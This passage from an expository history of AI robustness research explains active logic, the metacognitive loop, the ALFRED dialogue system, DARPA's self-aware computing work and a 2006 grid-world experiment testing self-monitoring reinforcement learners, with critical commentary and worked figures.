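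Another approach adds truth values, so that P can be both true and false. "P or Q" and not-P can then both count as true while Q is only false, which blocks step 3. Logicians can also add operators such as "possibly". If P is true in one possible situation and not-P is true in another, then both are possible, but it doesn't follow that everything is possible.

These logics limit the damage but don't settle whether the doctor should prescribe penicillin. Anderson and Perlis wanted a program to treat a contradiction as evidence that something needs attention. They used *active logic*, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had introduced as *step-logic*.

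### How active logic works

Textbook logic asks what follows from a set of premises, however long the proof takes. In active logic, a program has a finite list of beliefs at each step, and every inference takes one step. The program can use only what is on the list, so a consequence that it has not yet derived has no effect. Four rules do most of the work:

| Rule | If the list at step i contains | the list at step i + 1 contains |
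|---|---|---|
| Clock | Now(i) | Now(i + 1) |
| Inference | A and A → B | B |
| Inheritance | A, but not ¬A, where A is not Now(i) | A |
| Contradiction | P and ¬P | Contra(i, P, ¬P) |

The clock rule replaces the old time with the new one. Inheritance carries other beliefs forward, but if P and ¬P are both on the list, the program records the contradiction and carries neither forward. The three-step proof of Q fails because none of these rules turns P into "P or Q". A bad conclusion can still spread, but only one step at a time, which gives the program a chance to intervene.

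A program can also find out what it doesn't know by looking at its list, without a consistency check. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis demonstrated this with a puzzle from the AI researcher Robert Moore, in which a man reasons that he would know if he had a brother, so he must not have one. In the hardest of their three versions, the list at step 1 contains the facts that his parents have two sons and that, if so, he has a brother, but he has not yet combined them. At step 2 he concludes that he has a brother and also notes that he didn't know this at step 1. From that note he concludes at step 3 that he has no brother, and at step 4 he records the contradiction.

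By step 5 he has dropped both conclusions, but he concludes again that he has a brother because the facts about his parents are still on the list. He can't conclude again that he has no brother, because that would depend on his not having known of one a moment earlier. He ends up with the better-supported belief without anyone having ranked the two. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis warned that this way of resolving conflicts would not generalise as far as they wanted.

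### A lunch appointment

Anderson and Perlis illustrate the rules with two people, here called Ann and Ben, who have agreed to meet for lunch at noon. Ann has to leave at 11:45. The example uses one-minute steps for readability. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, a primer on the method, gives a tenth of a second as a more realistic figure.

At 11:15 Ann's list contains Now(11:15), Meet(Ben, Lunch, 12:00) and the rule Now(11:45) → Go(Lunch). At 11:16 the clock rule changes the first entry to Now(11:16), and inheritance keeps the other two. Only the time changes until 11:45, when Now(11:45) matches the rule's condition. The conclusion Go(Lunch) appears at 11:46 because the inference itself takes a step. A program that tracks time this way can also work out that a plan will take longer than the time left before a deadline.

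Ben is already at the restaurant. He expects to see Ann at noon, and he has a rule for turning expectations into beliefs when they fall due:

(Expect(x, t) ∧ Now(t)) → Assert(x)

Ann doesn't arrive. Apart from that rule, which stays on the list throughout, Ben's beliefs are as follows:

| Time | Ben's beliefs |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | Now(11:59), ¬See(Ann), Expect(See(Ann), 12:00) |
| 12:00 | Now(12:00), ¬See(Ann), Expect(See(Ann), 12:00) |
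| 12:01 | Now(12:01), ¬See(Ann), Expect(See(Ann), 12:00), Assert(See(Ann)) |
| 12:02 | Now(12:02), ¬See(Ann), Expect(See(Ann), 12:00), See(Ann) |
| 12:03 | Now(12:03), Expect(See(Ann), 12:00), Contra(12:02, See(Ann), ¬See(Ann)) |

At noon the rule's conditions hold, so at 12:01 Ben has an instruction to assert that he sees Ann, and at 12:02 he has the belief itself, which contradicts what he observes. At 12:03 he records the contradiction and drops both beliefs. He can regain ¬See(Ann) by looking again, but he can't regain See(Ann), because the rule for expectations applied only at noon. The recorded contradiction is the anomaly that the metacognitive loop can respond to, for example by having Ben phone Ann.

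This method turns a failed prediction into a contradiction in the knowledge base, so a program can use the same rule to detect that a friend is late or that two medical records conflict. Deliberately adding a false belief such as See(Ann) would be unsafe in an explosive logic, where any contradiction lets the program derive every statement.

### What active logic misses

The contradiction rule catches only direct contradictions, in which one sentence is the negation of the other. Suppose a medical program has these three beliefs:

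- The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner.
- Either the patient does not take warfarin, or aspirin is not safe for her.
- Aspirin is safe for her.

They can't all be true, but no two of them are direct opposites. The inference rule needs an "if... then" sentence, and the second belief is an "either... or" sentence, so the four rules never expose the conflict. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accepted that a contradiction of this sort might stay hidden indefinitely. Meanwhile the program may recommend aspirin. If someone had written the second belief as "if the patient takes warfarin, aspirin is not safe for her", the direct contradiction would have appeared one step later. Even a contradiction that the rules can reach may take a while to appear. At a tenth of a second per step, one that is 50 steps away takes five seconds, which is a long time for a vehicle on a road.

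Even after a program drops two beliefs that directly contradict each other, it can also keep conclusions it drew from them. Suppose Ben has a rule that if he sees Ann, he orders for two. At 12:02 See(Ann) is on his list, so at 12:03 the order is too, and inheritance keeps it there after he has dropped See(Ann). Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis recognised that a program would have to investigate the beliefs that led to a contradiction as well as drop the contradictory pair. They hoped to add a way to trace those beliefs, much as Doyle's system does. They also thought that a program should sometimes leave a contradiction alone. Their example is Dudley, who must save Nell from an oncoming train and has no time to sort out his beliefs.

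They proposed a demanding test for the approach, which was whether a logic could be *self-stabilizing*. Such a logic would become consistent again, and stay consistent, after receiving any finite number of contradictory beliefs. They conjectured that a powerful and natural class of these logics exists, but did not prove it.

To define what active logic permits, Anderson and colleagues model an agent that may fail to recognise two occurrences of a sentence as the same sentence. In an early version, the agent forgot these mistaken distinctions after every step, and Johan Hovold showed that this made the logic explosive. Suppose the agent believes P, P → Q and ¬Q, but treats the first P as a different sentence from the P in P → Q. The other two beliefs imply ¬P, which in classical logic implies P → R for any R. Once the agent recognises that the two Ps are the same, it can infer R. The 2008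 version avoids this by keeping the distinctions from step to step, but an agent with inconsistent beliefs can then infer less. That version also covers only a single agent in a world that doesn't change.

The most important limit for brittleness is that someone or something has to supply the right expectation. Ben notices Ann's absence because his list includes the expectation that he will see her at noon and he specifically perceives that he doesn't. MYCIN had no such expectation in the cholera case, so the contradiction rule would not have helped.

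Anderson and Perlis reply that every real agent is in this position, because nobody can reason with conclusions they haven't yet reached. Since consistency is undecidable in general, any agent with a sufficiently expressive language has to find contradictions by hit or miss. They expect an indirect contradiction that causes trouble to show up sooner or later as a direct one.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a guarantee, but it doesn't show that active logic catches enough problems. Agents in the same position can differ widely in what they catch. A pharmacist would probably notice the problem with warfarin and aspirin at once. A person waiting for lunch has many expectations that he has never put into words, but Ben's program has only one, so it records no contradiction if Ann arrives on time and the kitchen has closed.

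## The proposal that systems should monitor and repair themselves, 2000s

In the lunch example, Ben's program has a single expectation and can phone Ann if that expectation fails. Anderson and Perlis wanted every autonomous system to have a broader version of this ability, with expectations about its own performance, a routine for checking them, and a set of responses for when one fails. They thought such self-monitoring was the key to any useful degree of non-brittleness.

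### The fence and the satellite

Their argument relies on two cases, which *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes most fully. One is the vehicle at the fence in the Grand Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The vehicle kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save its motors.

In the other case, mission control commanded a satellite to turn away from Earth and examine a distant star. This also pointed the satellite's communications dish away from Earth, and nobody had included a command to turn back. Mission control had to wait months for the satellite's orbit to bring it into a position where it could receive commands again.

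An expectation of forward progress would have exposed the vehicle's problem, and an expectation of regular contact with Earth would have exposed the satellite's. A single expectation about a result also covers many causes. A vehicle may stop because of a fence, deep mud or a broken axle, and its designer can write "the vehicle should be moving" without anticipating any of them.

A machine that detects a problem must also respond to it. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues (2010), in *The Metacognitive Loop*, suggest that even small random movements would have been better for the vehicle than staying stuck. That is probably right, although a vehicle that backs away from a fence it can't detect may drive into it again unless it records where it got stuck. A timer that turned the dish back towards Earth after two days of silence would also have rescued the satellite. The two cases are good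 evidence for giving machines expectations, but they don't show that a machine needs to reason about itself.

### The argument

Put together from the 2005 essay and the papers that followed it, the argument runs:

1. Designers cannot foresee every change that a system will meet.
2. People cope with unforeseen changes by noticing that an expectation has failed and responding to the failure. They seldom need a clever solution.
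3. A system is much smaller than its world and easier to model, so it can have accurate expectations about its own performance. A change in the world that harms its performance will violate one of them.
4. A few general responses, such as trying again or asking for help, are enough for most troubles.

A system will therefore recover from changes nobody foresaw if it represents what it should be achieving, checks whether it is doing so, and can use these general responses.

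*The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) uses the 2004 Grand Challenge to illustrate the limits of foresight. All fifteen vehicles qualified on a mile-long obstacle course, then failed in the longer race. Schmill and colleagues blame "defensive design", in which engineers try to list every way a system might fail and prepare for each. They add that learning doesn't solve the problem, because a learner adapts only in the ways its designers provided for. But some of the vehicles had mechanical failures, which self-monitoring could not have repaired. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005, so ordinary engineering could evidently fix many of the problems once people had seen them.

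The evidence about people comes from psychology. Students who judge more accurately which material is difficult tend to do better in exams. Patients with frontal lobe damage struggle when a word they have learned to use for big things starts to mean small things. The exam finding is a correlation and does not involve an unexpected change. The word test does involve one, but brain damage could also affect performance in other ways, such as by making any habit harder to drop.

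Haidarian and colleagues contrast their claim about people with the view behind Cyc. They argue that however much everyday knowledge a system has, it will meet anomalies that its knowledge doesn't cover. People aren't born with a method for every problem either, and learn special methods as they go. Schmill and colleagues give the example of someone who has always lived in a desert and suddenly finds herself on a skating rink. Walking feels wrong, so she becomes cautious and starts to learn how ice behaves. She also uses a good deal of knowledge to turn "be cautious" into taking short steps and holding the rail. Lenat's facts might help a system turn general responses into particular actions in the same way.

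The most original part of the argument compares the system with its world. Anderson and colleagues point out that nobody can model the whole world or tell in advance which parts of it to watch, whereas a system's performance measures are few and known. If a change in the world lowers performance, a self-monitor will detect the drop, and there is little reason to spend effort on changes that don't lower it. The system can then search the world selectively for whatever might explain the drop.

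Some systems can't observe their own performance, such as a spam filter that receives no correct labels. Monitoring performance can also reveal a problem too late, since a vehicle judged by its forward progress seems to do well until it drives off a cliff. Anderson and colleagues concede that a system can miss an opportunity when rewards rise in a part of the world it has learned to avoid, because its performance stays as expected.

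The general responses that Haidarian and colleagues list are giving up, asking for help, trying again, ignoring the problem, making small random changes, confirming the data, checking the equipment, shutting down and starting to train. The list covers almost any situation because a system can always give up. But giving up does not restore performance to the expected level, which perturbation tolerance requires.

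Anderson and colleagues write that a system that could move to a safe state and call for help would often be a significant improvement on the state of the art. Their argument supports this modest conclusion fairly well, provided the system detects its failures. It gives less support to the more ambitious conclusion that the system will also recover, because recovery depends on how often one of the general responses happens to work, and only experiments can settle that.

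### How the metacognitive loop works

The loop starts from expectations. Some are about a single action, for example that moving one square left will lower the horizontal position reading by one. Others are about overall performance, such as the usual time between rewards. Monitoring then goes through three stages, which the designers call *note*, *assess* and *guide*.

The anomaly that the system detects is a direct contradiction in active logic, but in a learning program it may be a number too far from its expected value.

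In Anderson and Perlis's version, the system assesses an anomaly by matching it against a stored list of anomaly types. Each type leads to a list of possible repairs, and the system chooses one according to the time available and other factors. When Ann is late, Ben's program finds "missed appointment" and takes the first option, which is to phone her. If no type matches, the system can ask for help, use trial and error, put the task on hold, give up or ignore the anomaly. Both lists can change as the system learns.

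To guide a response into place, the system may insert one belief or retrain a neural network. It monitors the repair as it would any other task, so a failed repair counts as a new anomaly.

The system could then spend all its time repairing its repairs. To prevent this, Anderson and Perlis keep the loop's own reasoning shallow and quick, and give the system an expectation about how long progress should take. If too long passes without progress on a goal, the system treats the delay as an anomaly and has to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. Active logic suits this because it tracks the time that reasoning takes.

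False alarms are another cost. Suppose that over some period the loop makes D correct detections, each worth V on average in saved performance, and raises F false alarms, each costing I through an unnecessary repair. Anderson and colleagues show that the loop improves performance when

D × V > F × I.

If a timely repair saves 200 units of reward and an unnecessary one loses 20, the loop produces a net gain as long as it raises fewer than ten false alarms for every correct detection. The loop's computing time is counted separately. The formula is hard to apply in advance because D and V depend on how often unforeseen changes will happen and how much harm they will do.

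Some changes, called "barrier perturbations", stop a task altogether, and for these the calculation matters less. A program can't carry out a command that contains a word missing from its dictionary, so doing nothing is not sensible.

### Trainers, trainable modules and an overseer

Anderson and Oates (2007), in *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, define a relationship in which a monitor receives information about a component's state and sends control information back. They call this *metacognitive monitoring and control* if the component does cognitive work, such as planning or learning.

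Anderson and Perlis built this relationship into an architecture with three kinds of part. Trainable modules do the ordinary work, such as steering a robot or recognising people, and some may reason with symbols. Trainers are learning procedures that adjust those modules. An overseer runs the metacognitive loop. It decides when a trainer starts or stops, makes simple changes itself, and may order a new module if no existing one comes close to handling the problem.

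They imagined a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. In thick dust, its cameras may fail while its heat sensors still find survivors. In a fire, the heat sensors become less useful, and listening for voices may work best. The overseer would register that some detectors had stopped performing as expected and rely more on the others. If the dust persisted, the overseer could have a trainer retrain the vision module on dusty scenes and keep the old settings for when the air cleared.

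Almost everything in this design can adapt except the overseer. Anderson and Perlis called training it an "intriguing" possibility but left it outside the scope of their essay. A fixed overseer may be brittle too. If it allows a retrained module one hour to show progress, and the robot moves to a building where learning takes three hours, the overseer may abandon every repair before it has had time to work.

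Their design offers a partial answer. The overseer follows a fixed procedure, but the expectations, anomaly types and repairs it uses can change, and the system can reset its time limits according to a goal's importance. The procedure is simple enough to leave little room for error, so most of the risk lies in the information it uses, where a wrong entry can still cause errors.

### "Send the Boston train to New York"

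The University of Maryland group applied these ideas to conversation, in which people constantly check whether they have understood each other. They started with TRAINS-96, an existing program that let people direct simulated trains in ordinary English.

Suppose two trains are at Boston and a user types "Send the Boston train to New York". The program picks the wrong train, so the user says "no" and repeats the command. The original program sent the same train again. In Anderson and Perlis's account, the enhanced version kept a record of how it had turned "the Boston train" into "the train in Boston" and then into one particular train. It treated the "no", followed by the same command, as a contradiction. It then traced the likely mistake to its choice of train and picked another. If there was no other train at Boston, it asked the user to name the one she meant.

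A later system, ALFRED, dealt with a wider range of problems. If a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it found that "Metro" was missing from its dictionary and asked the user what the word meant. Once the user explained that "Metro" was another word for "Metroliner", a train already in its records, ALFRED carried out the command. It could learn new commands in the same way, as long as the user could explain them in terms of old ones.

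To do this, ALFRED stored a word's spelling separately from the concept it expresses and the thing it refers to. It could therefore record that it had only a spelling for "Metro", or that two spellings referred to the same train. A program that treats a word and its meaning as one item cannot record that the meaning is missing.

ALFRED also had expectations about time. If a user did not answer a question within the expected period, it repeated the question and monitored whether this repair worked. If the user still did not answer, ALFRED asked whether everything was all right, and after more silence it stopped expecting an answer.

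These exchanges show that the loop can be built and can handle problems that defeated the original program. They are weaker evidence about brittleness, because they are individual cases and not success rates over many users and many kinds of trouble. The designers had also foreseen that users would type unknown words, and had given the system both the expectation that words would be in the dictionary and the idea of asking about those that weren't. They did not have to foresee "Metro" itself, because one expectation about vocabulary covers thousands of words. That expectation doesn't help, however, when a user types a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense.

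### One monitor for any system

Early versions of the loop were closely tied to particular programs and used hand-written rules about them. The group then set out to build a single module that engineers could attach to almost any *host*, the group's term for the program being monitored. *Improving Robustness with Generalized Meta-Cognition*, a project page from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, predicted that engineers would spend less time writing error-handling code.

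The module is based on the hypothesis that systems can meet countless changes but fail in only a limited number of ways. It represents those ways in three *ontologies*, here meaning networks of linked concepts. The *indications* ontology contains signs of trouble, such as "reward not received". The *failures* ontology contains possible causes, such as "sensor failure" or "model error", and the *responses* ontology contains remedies, such as "rebuild models". Engineers connect these general concepts to each host system's sensors and corrective actions.

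Earlier versions went directly from a sign of trouble to a response. The designers added the failures ontology because one sign can have several causes, and some causes become likely only when several signs appear together.

Schmill, Josyula and colleagues (2007), in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, trace the Boston train through all three networks:

1. The user sees the wrong train leave and types "No". ALFRED's record of what the user wants now contains a contradiction.
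2. The module classifies this as an unexpected change of state. It considers two causes, an error in the record of the user's wishes and an error in how ALFRED carried out the command.
3. It tries the record first and deletes the earlier wish. ALFRED can continue, and it asks for a new command.
4. The user repeats the request, which produces another contradiction. The module now turns to how ALFRED carried out the command, and revisits the assumption that any train at Boston would do. ALFRED sends a different train.

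Schmill and colleagues call step 3 a *recovery*, not a *repair*, because ALFRED could carry on but could make the same mistake again.

In this version, activation spread along the links from one concept to the next. The 2008 version treated the ontologies as a Bayesian network, which gives each concept a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Cox and Perlis (2011), in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, explain that each concept is a yes-or-no variable: an indication is present or absent, a failure has happened or not, and a response will or won't repair it. The module observes the indications and calculates the probabilities of the other variables.

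Suppose a robot does not receive an expected reward, and the only possible causes are a broken sensor and an outdated model of where the rewards are. If models go out of date four times as often as sensors break, and either fault would explain the missing reward equally well, the probability of an outdated model is 80%. The same sensor then gives a strange reading that is twelve times as likely if the sensor is broken as if it is working. The odds change from 4 to 1 for an outdated model to 3 to 1 for a broken sensor, so the probability of a broken sensor rises from 20% to 75%.

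The module in Schmill and colleagues' paper ranks responses by multiplying each one's cost by its probability of failure. If it tries the lowest-scoring response first, it can favour drastic measures. Suppose a small adjustment costs 10 and has a 30% chance of working, while a complete reset costs 100 and has a 95% chance. The adjustment scores 10 × 0.7 = 7 and the reset scores 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the module would reset the system. But trying the adjustment first and resetting only if it fails would cost 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80 on average, compared with 100 for resetting immediately. Cox and Perlis instead describe choosing the response with the highest expected utility, which could avoid the problem if the utilities allow for later attempts.

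If a response fails, the module lowers that response's probability of success, adds any new evidence and chooses again. Schmill and colleagues had not settled how to decide that a response has failed. Some repairs take time, and a learner that has just discarded its old policy will do badly for a while even if discarding it was right.

They also concede that a simple learner hardly needs such a module, because the learner can fail in few ways and has few possible responses. A programmer could anticipate them all and write the monitoring into the learner itself. To show the benefits of a general module, they began building a more complicated host around a simulated Mars rover, with an interface for English commands and a component that enforces security rules.

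### Who supplies the expectations?

According to Haidarian and colleagues, the host's designer supplies the initial expectations, and the system can later adjust them or learn new ones. This looks like a return to defensive design, since someone still has to foresee what could go wrong.

The best reply is that describing success is easier than listing the causes of failure, as the fence example suggests. Anderson and Perlis also mention a suggestion that deciding what a system should expect in each state may be useful in itself, because it may expose problems before anyone builds the system.

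Learned expectations reduce the designer's work, but if performance declines gradually, the expectations can decline with it. Suppose a monitor compares each month's performance with the previous month's and raises an alarm if it falls by more than 15%. A system that gets 5% worse every month will never trigger the alarm, although after a year it will have lost 46% of its original performance. A fixed standard would catch the decline, but someone would have to set it, and revise it if the task changed for good reasons.

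### Self-awareness, self-improvement and DARPA

In this work, systems detect problems through self-awareness and repair them through self-improvement. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* (Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, 2007) equates the note stage with "self-awareness" and lists the ability to make targeted changes to oneself as a separate requirement. A vehicle that could only detect problems could register that it was stuck and stay there. If a learner could retrain itself but not detect problems, it would have no good way of telling when to start or stop.

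Ronald Brachman made the point in 2002 that a system must know enough about its goals, actions and results to detect when it is not achieving those goals. In draft notes, John McCarthy (2004) wrote that self-awareness helps people achieve their goals and would be important for advanced computer systems too. His slides, *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (2004), list what such a system might be aware of. The easy items are battery level and available memory, and the others include its current activities, its purposes, and what it knows and doesn't know.

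DARPA held a workshop on the subject in Washington in April 2004. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri (2007), in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, distinguish three abilities that the word "self-awareness" can blur:

- *Self-monitoring* means checking and adjusting one's internal processes for a purpose. Operating systems and insects do this without any general reasoning.
- *Self-explanation* means recounting and justifying one's actions.
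- *Explicit self-awareness* means having a full model of oneself, including one's history, abilities and goals, in a form that one's general reasoning can use.

They borrow an example from McCarthy to show what the third ability adds. Unlike a fish, a self-aware swimming robot could review its past swimming while at rest, take lessons from a better swimmer and think about designing a better robot.

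Among existing systems, the report describes the metacognitive loop and KRAKEN, the program Cyc used to collect knowledge from its users. KRAKEN had no representation of why it was asking a question, so it could not choose the most useful one or tell when it was annoying someone. Cycorp had begun to store a record of each conversation for the system to reason about. Michael Anderson, who had developed the metacognitive loop with Perlis, was one of the report's three authors, so the loop's inclusion is not an independent endorsement.

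Amir and colleagues also concede in the report that adaptability and robustness do not "necessarily require explicit self-awareness, or even general reasoning". The vehicle at the fence needed only self-monitoring. Many researchers predicted that explicit self-awareness would become necessary for higher degrees of robustness.

Anderson and Perlis imagine a robot called MarSciE that classifies rocks on Mars. It scored over 90% at a desert test site, but on Mars it labels nearly everything "unknown". It tests itself on rocks of known types and gets them all right, so it concludes that its categories may not suit the local rocks. It sorts the unknown samples into four groups and sends them to Earth, where scientists merge two of the groups and identify another as a new kind of rock. To do this, MarSciE has to represent the fact that it uses categories and can change them.

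They admitted that such a robot was beyond the state of the art, though they thought most of the skills it needed already existed. MarSciE also has an advantage in the story, because a long run of "unknown" labels is an obvious anomaly. A classifier that forced every Martian rock into a familiar category would have produced a normal-looking report, much as MYCIN did for the cholera patient.

DARPA was also interested in hardware. It sponsored a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on computers that adjust their own operation, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Self-Aware Computing*. The project's final report, also titled *Self-Aware Computing* (2009), describes machines that repair themselves and adapt to high-level goals and current conditions.

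### The dispute with Brooks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks favoured a design with no central reasoner. As Anderson and Perlis describe it, engineers build a robot by adding one layer of control after another, each for a particular kind of situation. Every layer receives sensor information and responds to the parts relevant to it. Layers affect each other directly only by activating or suppressing certain pathways, though they also interact through the robot's actions. Brooks held that this approach could eventually match the flexibility and robustness of human intelligence.

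Anderson and Perlis agreed that layers like these can produce fast, fluid behaviour, but thought that human flexibility also required deliberation and the ability to reconsider. They proposed adding a layer of symbolic reasoning on top that could retrain the layers below as well as suppress them.

The fence example doesn't settle the question, because an engineer working in Brooks's style could add a layer that backs up and turns whenever the wheels spin but the vehicle stays where it is. That layer would contain the same expectation of forward progress without reasoning about it.

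Anderson and Perlis have a stronger case when a layer itself becomes faulty. Suppose damage makes a robot pull to the left and keep hitting walls. An escape layer would free it each time, but the steering would remain faulty. An overseer could detect that collisions had become more frequent and have the steering retrained. A defender of Brooks might answer that an engineer could give the steering layer its own learning rule, so that it corrected the pull without an overseer. The overseer's advantage would then be that it could choose between remedies, such as retraining the steering or checking a wheel. Anderson and Perlis cited arguments published elsewhere for their view that layers were not enough, and their essay reports no experiment comparing the two designs under the same change.

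## Tests of self-monitoring learners and self-modelling robots, 2003 to 2025

The Maryland group added self-monitoring to several programs to test whether it made them less brittle. In 2003 Hennacy, Swamy and Perlis built a navigation agent that steered with a neural network. A monitor recorded each collision and its circumstances, then either restarted the network with different weights or retrained it on particular inputs. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the agent behaved better during training and learned to navigate sooner, but gave no figures.

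In the group's most thorough test, in 2006, Anderson and colleagues changed the rewards in a small simulated world and compared a standard reinforcement learner with five versions that monitored their own results.

### A learner in a changing grid

The world was a grid of 8 by 8 squares, with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The learner could move one square up, down, left or right. Whenever it reached a reward, the program moved the learner to another square at random.

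It used *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a table with one number for each move from each square. The number Q(s, a) estimates the reward that will follow from making move a on square s, with later rewards counting for less. After every move, the program updates the table:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(next) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and Q(next) is the highest number for any move from the square it has reached. The discount γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, was 0.9. The part in square brackets is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and what the table predicted. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each update closed half that gap. Suppose a corner that used to give a reward of 10 now gives −10. If we ignore the Q(next) term, the number for the last move into that corner falls from 10 to 0 after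 one visit, and to −5 after a second.

The learner usually made the move with the highest number, but 5% of the time it moved at random. The random moves let it discover changes in places it had learned to avoid.

After 10,000 moves the learner had a good but imperfect policy. The experimenters then abruptly changed the rewards and let it make another 10,000 moves. They tried 22 such changes and ran each one 20 times. One change raised rewards of 25 and 5 to 35 and 15. The most severe change swapped a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10.

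They scored each learner by dividing its average reward per move by the average for a perfect policy. With a reward of 10 in one corner and a penalty of 10 in the other, a perfect policy earns 1.43 per move, so a learner that earns 0.86 scores 0.6. No learner could score 1, because random moves waste time.

They also estimated the size of each change:

size = T/16 + 3V₊ + V₋

T is the number of squares, out of 64, from which the best direction changes. V₊ is 1 if a penalty has become a reward, and V₋ is 1 if a reward has become a penalty; each is otherwise 0. Swapping the reward of 10 and the penalty of 10 therefore gives 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 gives 0, because the old directions still work.

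A penalty that becomes a reward counts triple because the learner has learned to avoid it. Even from a square next to the corner that holds it, the learner will step in by chance only 1.25% of the time, because it moves at random 5% of the time and only one in four of those moves goes in the right direction.

The standard learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the size of the change and performance. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually in a world that stays the same, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long relearning takes.

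### Five monitors

The simplest monitor compared each reward with the expected one. After three unexpected rewards in a row, it erased the learner's table, and the learner started again.

A more sensitive monitor also raised an alarm when a reward took three times as long as usual to reach, or when the average reward per move fell to 85% of its expected value. It erased the table after three alarms of any kind. Two other monitors used the same alarms but kept the table, and raised the learner's share of random moves from 5% to 80% to make it explore. One held the share at 80% for 2,000 moves, while the other lowered it gradually to 5% over the same 2,000 moves.

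The most elaborate monitor could either erase the table or increase exploration. It scored each alarm for seriousness:

| Alarm | Score |
|---|---|
| A penalty has become a reward | 4 |
| An above-average reward has become a penalty | 4 |
| Any other reward has become a penalty | 2 |
| An above-average reward has fallen below 75% of its expected value | 3 |
| Any other unexpected reward | 1 |
| A reward takes three times as long as usual to reach | 2 |
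| The average reward per move is below 80% of its expected value | 2 |

After three alarms, the monitor added up the scores. If the total exceeded seven, it erased the table. Otherwise it raised the share of random moves by a tenth of the total, then let that share decline over 2,000 moves.

If a large reward turns into a penalty (4), the next reward takes too long to reach (2), and the average is later too low (2), the total is 8, so the monitor erases the table. If the alarms are instead a slow reward (2), a low average (2) and a reward slightly larger than expected (1), the total is 5, so the monitor keeps the table and raises the share of random moves from 5% to 55%.

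To avoid overreacting, this monitor also ignored further alarms about slow rewards or low averages for 50 moves after the first, and waited 2,000 moves after each response so that it had time to work.

The scores, averaged over all 22 changes, were as follows:

| Version | All 10,000 moves after the change | Last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simplest monitor | 0.545 | not given |
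| Sensitive monitor | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady high exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Declining exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Most elaborate monitor | 0.567 | not given |

### What the scores show

Over the full 10,000 moves, the most elaborate monitor improved performance by about 7% on average and the simplest by about 3%. The simplest monitor's advantage grew with the size of the change (correlation 0.79). It helped a great deal when a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10 swapped places, because relearning from nothing was much faster than correcting a table that was wrong everywhere. When rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the monitored learner fell behind for a while because it had erased a policy that still worked.

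The sensitive monitor responded faster to large changes, but it also reacted to minor fluctuations. Some learners went through three or four policies in a single run, although the experimenters changed the world only once. Overall, the extra sensitivity brought almost no benefit.

Steady high exploration had the lowest score over the whole period but the highest over the last 2,000 moves. The random moves reduced the learner's reward at first, but gave it a more accurate table to use later. Over 10,000 moves it trailed the standard learner by 0.020 per move, or 200 points in total, but by the end it was ahead by 0.10 per move. If both had continued at those rates, it would have caught up after another 2,000 moves. The most elaborate monitor's lead may also depend on when the test stopped, but Anderson and colleagues give no separate score for its last 2,000 moves.

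Accounts of that monitor differ slightly. In 2006 the group reported that it did as well as or better than the standard learner after every change. In 2007 Anderson and colleagues mentioned some underperformance after mid-sized changes, and Haidarian and colleagues repeated this in 2010. Both later papers also include doing nothing among the monitor's possible responses, whereas the version described in 2006 always explored or started again after three alarms.

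The experiment was an easy test of whether monitoring helps with unforeseen changes, because every change altered the rewards and the monitors were built to check rewards. The experimenters also designed the most elaborate monitor after seeing how the others performed, then tested it on the same 22 changes, so its cut-offs may suit those changes better than new ones. In later tests, outside evaluators avoided this problem by choosing the changes and keeping them secret. A comparison with a standard learner that always explored more would have shown how much of the benefit came from exploring at the right moment.

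In another respect, the test made it harder for monitoring to show an advantage, because the standard learner never stopped learning and would eventually have adapted anyway. Many systems in use have fixed policies, since random exploration can be dangerous and continual learning can make a system drift. Such a system will not recover unless something detects the problem and changes its policy. Anderson and colleagues expected monitoring to be especially important for these systems, but did not test one.

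They also tested two other learning methods, SARSA and prioritized sweeping, and found that changes harmed them about as much as they harmed Q-learning. They inferred that monitoring would help all three equally. That seems plausible for monitors that erase everything learned, since a learner that starts again doesn't depend on its earlier learning.

### When monitoring pays

By the group's condition, a monitor gives a net benefit only if the number of correct detections times their average gain exceeds the number of false alarms times their average loss. This helps to explain the results, because each run contained only one real change and so allowed only one useful detection. If erasing an outdated table gains 1,000 points and erasing a good one loses 600, a monitor with one false alarm per run still gains 400 points overall, but one with two loses 200.

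A monitor can improve this balance by raising fewer false alarms or by choosing a less drastic response when the evidence is weak. The most elaborate monitor did both. But its caution sometimes made it slower than the sensitive monitor after large changes, especially when a reward and a penalty had swapped places. The learner avoided the corner where the penalty had been, so the monitor lacked the information to gauge how serious the change was. Anderson and colleagues suggested that an alarm could make the learner visit squares it had neglected.

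A correct detection can also do harm. The simplest monitor correctly detected the swap of 19 and 21, but erasing the table was the wrong response. The average value of a detection therefore depends on the response as well as the detector.

It is hard to predict how the balance would change in a larger world. Anderson and colleagues assumed that recovery gets harder as the world becomes more complex, which would make a timely response more valuable. But mistakenly erasing a policy that took weeks to learn would also be a much greater loss.

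Computing costs also matter, though they were negligible in this experiment. In an example from the paper, a unit of performance is worth $1 and a unit of computing costs 10 cents. A plain system produces one unit of performance from one unit of computing, while a monitored system produces two from ten. The paper gives their relative value as 2 to 1 in favour of monitoring, but after computing costs the monitored system earns $1.00 and the plain one 90 cents, a much smaller advantage.

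### A tank that learned to shoot first

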